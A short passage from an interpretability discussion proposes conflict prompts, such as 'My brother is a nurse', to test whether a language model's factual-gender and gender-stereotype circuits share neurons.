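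Shared neurons are also harder to interpret when the tasks have the same answer. Both "sister" and "nurse" lead to "she", so a circuit or neuron that simply favours "she" looks equally useful in both tasks. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, had a similar problem with a small model that edits strings of symbols. One operation copies a string and another copies it and repeats the last symbol, so their outputs are mostly the same. The researchers therefore also measured cross-task faithfulness using only the positions where the two correct outputs differ.

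Testing whether gender tasks share a mechanism would require prompts in which factual and stereotypical gender disagree, such as "My brother is a nurse. The nurse is nice, isn't". Here "brother" implies "he", while the stereotype of nurses implies "she". Researchers could run the factual and the stereotype circuit on such prompts, or swap the activations of the shared neurons. If the stereotype circuit still produced "she" and the factual one "he", the model would have two mechanisms that normally agree. If both circuits produced "he", that would be much better evidence of a common mechanism than both producing "she" after "sister" and "nurse".
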